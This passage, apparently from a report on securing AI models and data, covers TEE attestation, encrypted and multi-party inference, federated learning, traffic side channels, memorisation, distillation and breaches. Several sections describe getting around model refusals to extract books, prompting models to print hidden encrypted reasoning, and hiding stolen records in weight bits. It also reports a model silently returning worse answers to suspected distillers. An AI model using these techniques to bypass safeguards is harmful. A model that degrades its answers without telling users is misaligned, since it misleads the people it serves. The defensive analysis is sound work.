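*Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses a second security component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM records the software a machine starts, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM belongs to one of its machines. The customer checks that the TPM's record matches the TEE's report. A match is evidence that both came from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements the method needs.

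*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method. Every processor that supports a TEE has a unique identifier, and the organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing it. The customer verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in the manufacturer's evidence also appears in one of the organisation's certificates. An attacker can extract a key from their own server, but the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, and a cloud provider such as Google or Microsoft would not have signed a certificate containing that identifier.

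In tests, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check, whereas getting a signed record from a TPM takes roughly 300 to 550. It works with Intel and AMD processors, and with Arm's design in emulation. Sakurai compares it with several alternatives:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
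| DCEA | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel, in the prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a shared register | Those in the register |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project from the paper of the same name. Its members inspect machines in person and record each machine's location. The Ritual employee's essay reports that the alliance's planned automatic checks were not yet running, and that inspecting processors one by one won't work at large scale.

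TEE Anchor is probably the easiest of these to adopt, since it needs neither new hardware nor the chipmaker's permission. But a certificate shows only that an organisation once claimed a processor, so the organisation has to revoke the certificate when it sells the machine. Somebody might also have extracted the key before the machine was delivered. On Intel servers, the organisation can guard against this by resetting the platform's identity when the machine arrives.

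The method would also fail against Shen and Qin's attack. A hacker who takes over the host software of a Milan server in a guarded data centre can extract its seed remotely. Reports forged with that seed would carry an identifier that the provider has signed, so they would pass TEE Anchor's check until the provider discovered the theft and revoked the certificate.

Proof of location is most useful to customers of large, well-guarded providers. A small host can sign certificates too, but the customer still has to judge its physical security, perhaps through an independent audit. For a server on the hospital's premises, the certificate would only confirm what the AI company already knew, that the hospital has the machine. The company could install the server in a sealed case and inspect it regularly, or keep its most valuable models off the premises.

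## Can cryptography replace trusted hardware?

A TEE decrypts data inside a chip, so its protection fails if someone breaks the chip or forges its attestation. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data without decrypting it, or to split it so that no single machine holds all of it. Users then rely mainly on mathematics instead of a chip, though with some methods they must also trust several organisations not to collude. All of these methods are much slower than ordinary computing.

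### Adding numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return a result that only the user can decrypt. It protects the user's prompt and answer from whoever runs the server.

The earlier neural network step used inputs 3 and 1 with weights 0.2 and 0.7 to get 1.3. To work in whole numbers, the server uses weights of 2 and 7, and the user divides the answer by 10. In this toy scheme, the arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, and the user's secret key is 37. To encrypt a number m, the user picks a random number a and a small random error e, then computes b = 37a + 100m + e. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b).

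1. With a = 1234 and e = 1, the user encrypts 3 as (1234, 5959). With a = 5678 and e = 2, the user encrypts 1 as (5678, 188).
2. The server multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 7, then adds them to get (2214, 3234).
3. The user computes 3234 − 37 × 2214, which wraps around to 1316. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 13, so the answer is 1.3.

Anyone could break this version by trying every key. Real schemes replace the key and the random number with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients. They also need the errors, because without them an attacker who knew some of the plaintexts could find the key with ordinary algebra. But the errors grow with each operation. In this example they started at 1 and 2 and reached 16. An error of 50 would have made the user round to the wrong answer.

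### Why a language model takes so long

Multiplying an encrypted number by a known weight takes fairly little computation, but a language model also has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, for example when it relates one word of the prompt to another. The toy scheme scales each plaintext by 100, so the product of two would be scaled by 10,000 and fill the scheme's whole range. Real schemes have a much larger range and divide out the extra factor after each multiplication, but this uses up some of the range.

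*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the ciphertext through bootstrapping, which in effect decrypts it while it remains inside another layer of encryption. In the paper's GPU tests, bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that one layer of the model needed to generate a token. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter model also grew from about 16 gigabytes to hundreds when converted into a form that the server could multiply with ciphertexts.

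CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, can add and multiply but can't directly compute an exponential or a division. Language models need both, so engineers replace them with polynomials that are accurate only over a limited range. A wider range needs a longer polynomial and more multiplications, and language models need a wide range because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest.

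Park, Park and colleagues (*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, 2026) reduced those extreme values by adding fixed tokens before the prompt and spreading large values across many coordinates. Fan, Chen and colleagues (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, 2026) found that the model tolerates much cruder approximations than earlier researchers used. For one function, they cut the average polynomial degree from 64 to 23. They set the ranges from sample text and added a safety margin because an unusual prompt could produce values outside them.

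### The fastest encrypted models

The best times have improved quickly. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 295 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.3 seconds with the same model, prompt length and number of H100s, and slightly less on another type of GPU. It also reports that a later version of Park and colleagues' system takes 20 seconds on that second type of GPU.

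| Study | Model | Tokens | GPUs | Time to process the prompt | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s | Not measured |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | Not measured |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366.4 s | Not measured |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096, only the last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
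| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512 | 1 A100 | Not reported separately | 97 s |

Generating an answer is the bigger obstacle. At 33 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take 110 minutes. The real time would be slightly longer, because Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied by 32, and they left out the step that picks each token.

These systems also protect less than a TEE can. The server holds the weights in readable form, so a model owner can't use these systems to hide a model from the server's operator. Encrypting the weights as well would turn every fast multiplication into a slow one. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol, because their design doesn't prove that the server ran the right model.

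### Splitting each number between servers

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), two or more parties compute on data that none of them can read. Suppose a phone user wants two servers to compute with the numbers 3 and 5, in arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The phone splits 3 into the random shares 58 and 45, which add up to 103 and wrap around to 3. It splits 5 into 20 and 85. The first server gets 58 and 20, and the second gets 45 and 85. Neither server's shares reveal anything about the original numbers.

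To add the numbers, each server adds its own shares without communicating with the other, giving 78 and 30. These total 108, which wraps around to 8. Multiplication is harder. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the usual method, which needs three numbers prepared in advance: random a and b, and their product c. The servers hold shares of these numbers but don't know the numbers themselves. If a = 11 and b = 24, then c = 264, or 64 after wrapping around.

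1. The servers exchange messages to find 3 − 11 = −8 and 5 − 24 = −19. Since a and b are random, the differences don't reveal 3 or 5.
2. Each server uses its shares to compute its part of c − 8b − 19a + (−8)(−19).
3. The parts add up to 64 − 192 − 209 + 152 = −185, which wraps around to 15.

The servers need a fresh triple for each multiplication, because reusing one would reveal how the secret numbers are related. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) identifies these multiplications as the main communication bottleneck. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports that GPU systems can now do the large matrix multiplications quickly, and that most of the remaining overhead comes from nonlinear functions and rounding.

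The exchanges also have to happen in order, so their delays add up. If a token needs 600 exchanges, servers in the same building, with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds per exchange, might wait a total of 0.06 seconds. Servers in different cities, with a delay of 20 milliseconds, would wait 12 seconds. The protocol is most trustworthy when independent organisations run the servers in separate places, but that distance also slows it down.

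If the two servers combine their shares, they recover everything, and the user can't detect it. Alternatively, the user and the model owner can be the two parties. This hides the prompt from the owner and the weights from the user, and no third party has to be honest. But the user's device has to stay connected and do a lot of the computation.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first MPC system tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, needed about five minutes per generated token with three parties. For an eight-token prompt and one token of output, it sent 1.8 GB of data. Most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters. Ma and colleagues' system, which assumes that at most one of its two servers is dishonest, runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the previous best of its type. This gain is useful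 but far too small to make a leading chatbot practical.

Newer mixture-of-experts models can leak information in another way, because they process each token with only a few of their subnetworks. *SecMoE* (2026) points out that in existing two-party protocols, the server could see which subnetwork a token activates and so learn something about the text. Its method hides the choice but adds some overhead.

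### Training on data that stay at home

Homomorphic encryption is even less practical for training. At You and colleagues' best speed, just reading a trillion tokens would take eight GPUs more than 5,000 years. The weights would also have to be encrypted, since training makes them depend on the secret data.

Federated learning instead leaves the data where they are. Each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends a server only the proposed changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and sends out a new version of the model. Google has used this method to improve its phone keyboard's predictions.

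An update can still reveal the data behind it, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from single updates. Secure aggregation therefore reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Suppose three hospitals want to change one weight by 4, −1 and 6, again in arithmetic that wraps around at 100. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask and keeps it secret from the server. One hospital adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

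| Hospital | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 | +20 | | 74 |
| B | −1 | −50 | | +70 | 19 |
| C | 6 | | −20 | −70 | 16 |

The server adds 74, 19 and 16 to get 109, which wraps around to 9, the sum of the three updates. Each number it received looks random. In practice, each pair agrees on one short secret and expands it into a mask for every weight.

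If hospital C loses its connection, the masks it shares with the others no longer cancel. The hospitals can prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares, so that enough of the others can help the server remove the leftover masks. But a dishonest server could then claim that C had dropped out, get help removing its masks and read its update. The usual protocol prevents this by adding a second mask to each update. The others help remove either a hospital's shared masks or its second mask, but never both.

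Secure aggregation protects each hospital's update from the server and the other hospitals. It doesn't protect the weights, because every hospital gets a copy of the model. A company that wants to keep its best model secret therefore can't use ordinary federated learning with outsiders. Large models are also slow to send, since an update to all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB. The server also can't inspect individual updates, which makes it harder to notice a participant trying to poison the model.

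### What the total gives away

The total can still expose one participant. If hospitals A and B tell the server their updates, it can subtract 4 and −1 from 9 to calculate that C sent 6. The server can also compare the totals from before and after a participant leaves. Even a total over thousands of people may show that somebody's text contained a rare word, because the weights for that word changed. The finished model may also have memorised some of its training data.

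Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what others see. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The number ε limits how much a person's data can change the probability of a result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, a result that had a 1% chance without someone's data has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. Each round of training increases ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

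To achieve differential privacy, the participants limit the size of each update and add random noise. With a limit of 5, hospital C's update of 6 becomes 5 and the total becomes 8. If the participants add noise with a typical size of 10 to the total, the average across three hospitals changes by about 3.3, which is more than the average update. Among 10,000 participants, the same noise changes the average by only 0.001. Differential privacy therefore works much better for a phone keyboard than for a few hospitals.

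Hospitals also have to decide whether to protect whole hospitals or individual patients. Limiting each hospital's update hides the contribution of a whole hospital. To protect individual patients, each hospital can limit the effect of each patient's records during its own training, which usually needs much less noise.

### Are TEEs the only practical option?

In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues claimed that TEEs were the only viable way to protect language-model inference. They argued that homomorphic encryption could make computation up to 10,000 times slower and took minutes to run even simple image-recognition networks. They said MPC had similar problems.

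Their estimate of the slowdown has held up better than their conclusion that encrypted language models were out of reach. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) counted 20 homomorphic systems that had run language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They still found encrypted inference roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and judged it too slow for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. They work at Duality Technologies, which sells encrypted computing, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

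The claim no longer holds for small models that classify short texts. You et al. ran a BERT model under homomorphic encryption in 4.9 seconds on eight H100s and 24.6 seconds on one A100. A hospital that wants to sort short medical notes could reasonably accept that delay. It could send encrypted notes to an AI company, which would keep its weights on its own machines, and neither side would need a TEE.

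For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whether cryptography is practical depends on the task. Someone who needs a yes-or-no answer about a short, very sensitive document might accept a 20-second wait. At $2 per GPU-hour, processing the prompt would cost about 10 cents. Conversation is still impractical because each further token takes half a minute or more.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works with much larger models, but its fastest version still needs trusted hardware nearby. The method hides the inputs with random masks and lets untrusted GPUs do most of the multiplication. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and 7, the inputs are 3 and 1, and the masks are 40 and 15. The untrusted GPU receives the masked inputs, 43 and 16, and returns 2 × 43 + 7 × 16 = 198. The trusted side subtracts the masks' contribution, 2 × 40 + 7 × 15 = 185,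 to get the correct answer, 2 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 13. It can work out the masks' contribution with little computation because it builds the masks from precomputed pieces.

With a 72-billion-parameter model, the trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. But the two sides must exchange data at every matrix multiplication, so they need a very fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues therefore suggest placing a GPU in a TEE next to the untrusted ones. The untrusted GPUs can read the weights, so the method suits open models. A competing system, MOSAIC, hides the weights too, but it adds noise to the results and doesn't check whether the untrusted GPUs computed them correctly.

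Chrapek and colleagues' claim therefore still holds for chatbots that run leading models, which are far larger than 8 billion parameters and often read thousands of private tokens. It also holds for a company that wants to run a large secret model on someone else's machines. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (2026), Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues also recommend TEEs for large services today. They expect designs that combine TEEs with cryptography to come next, and see homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal. Some of the paper's authors work at Prem AI, which sells private AI.

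## What leaks even when encryption and access control work?

Some information still gets out even when an AI company has encrypted every link, its systems check every request for permission, and nobody has broken its TEEs. Eavesdroppers can learn from the size and timing of encrypted messages, and customers can learn from the model's answers. People and programs can also misuse access the company meant them to have.

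### The shape of a streamed reply

A chatbot usually streams its reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text of these messages but not their length. With AES-GCM, the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a fixed overhead. If the overhead is 100 bytes, the tokens "You", " may", " have" and " a" are sent as messages of 103, 104, 105 and 102 bytes. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi can subtract 100 to get the length of each token.

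In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to guess an AI assistant's replies from the lengths of their encrypted tokens. It accurately reconstructed 29% of the replies and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, responded by adding text of random length to each message. Some other services already sent several tokens at a time, which hides the individual lengths.

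*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an eavesdropper can often recognise a topic even when tokens travel in groups. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

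The best classifier scored at least 98% against 13 of the 28 models, on a scale where guessing scores about 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. (The paper's text gives the number of models as 17, but its results show 13.) Message sizes alone were usually enough. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could catch 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. This projection rests on a small test. For several models, the share of correct alerts falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the conversations on the topic. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce the 10.5% figure. The 100% figure therefore probably means that the classifier raised no false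 alarms in a test of about that size.

A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 2,000 would pass such a test nearly a third of the time. Among 50,000 conversations, five of them about money laundering, it would raise 25 false alarms for one correct alert. The researchers acknowledge that they are extrapolating, and they expect a determined attacker to do better than they did, because more training data improved their results and people often return to a topic.

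The attack is more useful against someone the eavesdropper already suspects. If 100 of a suspect's 1,000 conversations concern the topic, the same classifier would catch 20 of them and might raise no false alarms.

The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
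| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Sending fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models in this test. Even the small reductions in the table may matter, because a high score doesn't guarantee useful alerts about a rare topic. In the main experiment, Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% with no added text, but an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the money-laundering conversations would have been wrong about 98% of those they flagged.

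Microsoft (2025) says that adding random text on its Azure service has weakened the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. That is plausible for mass surveillance, but less reassuring when a single suspect is being monitored. The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined or not replied.

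A service could hide much more by padding the whole reply to a standard length and sending it all at once, but users would have to wait for it. Encrypting the reply inside a TEE doesn't hide message sizes from the relay or the provider's load balancer, so a private service needs padding as well.

### Shortcuts that change the timing

Speculative decoding produces several tokens together when the software's guesses are right and fewer when they are wrong, so the timing of a reply depends on its text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used this timing to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. The attack was right 78 to 100% of the time across four versions of speculative decoding. When the models gave more varied answers, accuracy fell to 24% for one version, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. Recognising one of 50 known prompts is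 much easier than reading an unknown one. The researchers suggest padding messages and grouping tokens here too.

A prompt cache can leak information to another customer, even one who isn't watching the network. A model has to process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse its saved work on that text, so the second answer starts sooner. An attacker who shares the cache can guess how someone else's prompt began, send the guess and time the response.

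Suppose a clinic's software starts every prompt with "Patient diagnosis:" and the name of a disease. An attacker who knows this format could try 500 diseases and look for the one that gets an unusually quick response. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker can't confirm a result by repeating the test. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024, including on caches that reuse work for prompts with similar meanings, where a guess doesn't need to match the wording.

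In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial services by sending the same prompts from different accounts and comparing response times. They reported in 2025 that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. After the researchers notified them, at least five providers made changes, such as giving each organisation its own cache. OpenAI and Anthropic now state in their documentation that organisations do not share caches.

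Separate caches usually slow responses only a little, because most repeated text comes from a company's own instructions to the model. But all the users of one app may reach the model through the same company account, so a patient using the clinic's app might still be able to test guesses about another patient unless the clinic separates its users too.

### Text a model has memorised

Padding messages and separating caches reduces these leaks without changing what the service does. Leaks through a model's answers are harder to prevent, because the service exists to send those answers out. Encryption and access control protect stored copies and the channels between machines, but each answer is a function of the model's weights, which depend on the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes a TEE as a black box that conceals a process by default and reveals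 only selected parts, such as the output. A TEE working as designed will therefore still deliver any secret that the output contains to the user.

Models are most likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced memorised text instead, including people's contact details. They spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by comparing them with text from the web.

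*Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, reported much longer extractions in January 2026. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact passages:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
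|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

To get around refusals, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts and eventually refused to continue.

These results show that a model can memorise an entire book and that training it to refuse does not reliably stop it from reproducing the text. They are much weaker evidence that someone could extract a private medical record. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet, while the record may appear in the training data only once. The researchers also had the book, so they could supply its opening and check the result. An attacker without the original record can't easily distinguish a memorised diagnosis from an invented one. The risk is higher for records in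 a small fine-tuning dataset, because models are often trained on the same data several times.

Developers can remove duplicate passages before training, use differential privacy, or block answers that match protected text. A filter that looks for exact matches will miss a translation or a lightly altered copy. The safest course is to train only on records the model needs.

### Copying behaviour without the weights

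A thief who steals the weights gets the exact model, including abilities that nobody has tested, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An imitator who has only the model's answers must use computing power to train a different model to behave similarly, and that model may do poorly on tasks that the answers didn't cover.

A model's answers can occasionally reveal some of its weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They used the scores that the service returned for possible next tokens. OpenAI and Google later restricted access to such data. The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody appears to have recovered a leading model's full weights this way.

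Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can use it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese developers that collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

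Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, it involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports almost 200 million exchanges in total across five campaigns. The attributions come mainly from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports US export controls. Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity in the earlier campaigns.

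Stricter identity checks would make fraudulent accounts harder to open, but once an account exists, its requests look properly authorised. An egress limit hardly helps either. If each answer averages 1,000 tokens, 3 million answers a day use about 1.1 megabits per second, roughly a ninth of the 10-megabit-per-second limit that would delay a theft of the weights by days or weeks.

### Protecting the model's reasoning

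Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, because this shows another model how to reach the answer. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary. But the model may need its full reasoning later in the conversation, so the service gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next request.

Anthropic explains on a help page that users found they could get the model to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that preceded the reasoning. They didn't need the key, because the server decrypts the reasoning for the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning. They "did not break our encryption" or break into a database.

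Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes how they work:

- Customers who opened API accounts after August 31, 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
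- A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

The reduction of up to 99% is Anthropic's own early estimate, and it can't include distillers the company hasn't detected. It also measures how much data distillers collected, not how well they could imitate the model. 许 reports that a model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. It is hard to tell how much the summaries helped without the score before distillation, but an imitator limited to them could still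 end up with a capable model.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding the full reasoning may achieve little. After distillation, an imitator can use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. In the paper's experiments, after this training, simple attacks using easily available data improved reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text. The paper was published two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so it doesn't test the new defences directly.

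OpenAI's experiments suggest that the full reasoning is still worth protecting. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that models trained on exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security than models trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The two findings may be compatible if more reinforcement learning would have closed the gap. In that case, hiding the reasoning means imitation takes more training but doesn't prevent it.

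OpenAI has also made its models' reasoning harder to extract. In an internal test, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's service now discards protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and checks whether a model is putting its reasoning into instructions for other software.

These defences also affect honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears there. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 could originally give suspected distillers altered or worse answers without telling them. A researcher flagged by mistake couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or the safeguard. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and began telling users when it sent a flagged request to a different model.

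Javaheri and colleagues think examining many requests together may work better. As with other kinds of misuse, that is hard on a service that hides who sent each request.

### How much does an answer reveal?

A deployed model must reveal something about itself, but a provider can limit how much by restricting who uses the model, how many questions they ask and how much detail they get back. A service that sorts medical notes into urgent and not urgent returns one bit per note, so a million answers contain at most 125 kilobytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for a million chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each. A company can also keep its most dangerous model for internal use, so outsiders get no answers from it.

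The number of bits is only a rough guide to the danger. A competitor might be able to imitate the medical sorting service with tens of thousands of one-bit answers because the task is narrow, but those answers would reveal almost nothing about the model's other abilities. Limiting answers therefore protects a general model's other abilities much better than it protects its ability to do the narrow task.

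### People and programs with permission

Suppose a contractor grades 200 users' conversations a day to help improve a chatbot. The contractor's laptop is secure, and the system releases one conversation at a time, but the contractor can still photograph the screen with a phone. The log will look the same as on any other day.

Narrow access rights limit the damage. The contractor can see 50,000 conversations over 250 working days, while someone with access to a database of 10 million might be able to copy all of them overnight. The company can reduce the risk further by removing names and assigning fewer sensitive conversations to each person, but human grading still requires someone to read the conversations.

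Logs are better at revealing unusual behaviour than bad intentions. If a researcher who normally opens three checkpoints a week opens 300, an alert can stop the copying. But if the researcher opens one extra checkpoint for a competitor, the log will look much like that of a busy week. An alert sensitive enough to catch this would produce so many false alarms that staff might start ignoring it.

A log can also deter theft, because employees know that investigators may trace a leak to them. The deterrent is weaker for someone who is about to leave the country, or who fears a blackmailer more than losing their job. A second person who must approve access rarely watches what happens to the file afterwards.

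Trusted software can misuse its access in the same way. A training job usually relies on many outside packages, and those that run inside the job can generally read whatever it can. Malicious code that an attacker has added to one of them can therefore read a medical dataset without breaking any access rule. Network restrictions may stop the code from sending the records to the internet, but it could still hide them in the checkpoints that the job has permission to write.

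The malicious package could hide the records in the checkpoint by changing the last bit of each weight, which would usually have little effect on the model's answers. A model with a trillion weights has room for 125 gigabytes of hidden data. The checkpoint would still pass the registry's signature check. If the company later published the weights, the attacker could download them and recover the records.

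Rounding the weights before publication would destroy data hidden in their last bits, though an attacker might use a method that survives rounding. The company can also review packages and run most of them in separate processes that can't read both the records and the weights. At least one program still needs access to both, because training uses the records to change the weights.

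## Which real breaches would these designs have stopped?

Tighter access control would have prevented or reduced most of the publicly known breaches at AI companies and their suppliers. Encryption would have helped in fewer of them, and TEEs in hardly any. Eight cases from 2023 to 2026 show why.

### Storage and a database open to the internet

Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading them from the company's cloud storage. In June 2023 the security company Wiz discovered that the link opened the whole storage account, exposing 38 terabytes of data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed.

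The link contained an access token, a signed piece of text that specifies what its holder may do in the storage service. This token covered every folder, let its holder change and delete files, and was valid until 2051, although its creator could have limited it to reading one folder for a few days. The storage service checked only the token's signature and terms, so anyone with the link had the same rights. Microsoft's cloud kept no list of such tokens, which made this one hard for an administrator to find.

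A short-lived, read-only credential for the models' folder would have prevented the exposure. Encryption at rest did not protect the data from anyone with a valid token. Once the token leaked, the backups would have stayed secret only if the employees' computers had encrypted them first, with a key kept somewhere else. The token also let its holder replace the published models with malicious ones, which users could have detected if the models had been signed and they had checked the signatures.

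In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz found it within minutes, so other people may have found it too. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company.

A login requirement would have kept strangers out, and so would microsegmentation, since only DeepSeek's own programs needed to reach the database. Encrypting the disk would not have helped, because a database returns query results in readable form. A TEE could have protected the chats, though not the keys, if DeepSeek had run its model in an attested program that never logs prompts. This is the only one of the eight cases in which a TEE would clearly have kept people's data secret.

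### OpenAI's customer list at Mixpanel

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people navigated the website for its API, the service through which developers use its models. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* reports that the company detected a text-message phishing campaign on November 8, 2025. The attacker exported a dataset about OpenAI's customers, and Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy on November 25.

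According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, API requests, passwords or payment details. OpenAI first said the incident affected API users, then added in December that it also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website.

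Mixpanel has not explained exactly what the attackers obtained through phishing, but it replaced compromised credentials and reset every employee's password, which suggests they stole logins. Physical security keys would probably have prevented this, because a key registered with the real website will not work on a fake one. Zero trust inside OpenAI would have made no difference, since OpenAI had already sent the data to Mixpanel.

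OpenAI could have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel a random number for each user instead of a name and email address. Mixpanel can count how many people click a button without knowing their names, so the random number would have served nearly as well. The thief would then have had little to use for phishing OpenAI's customers, which was the main danger OpenAI warned them about. After the breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

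### From a security scanner to Mercor

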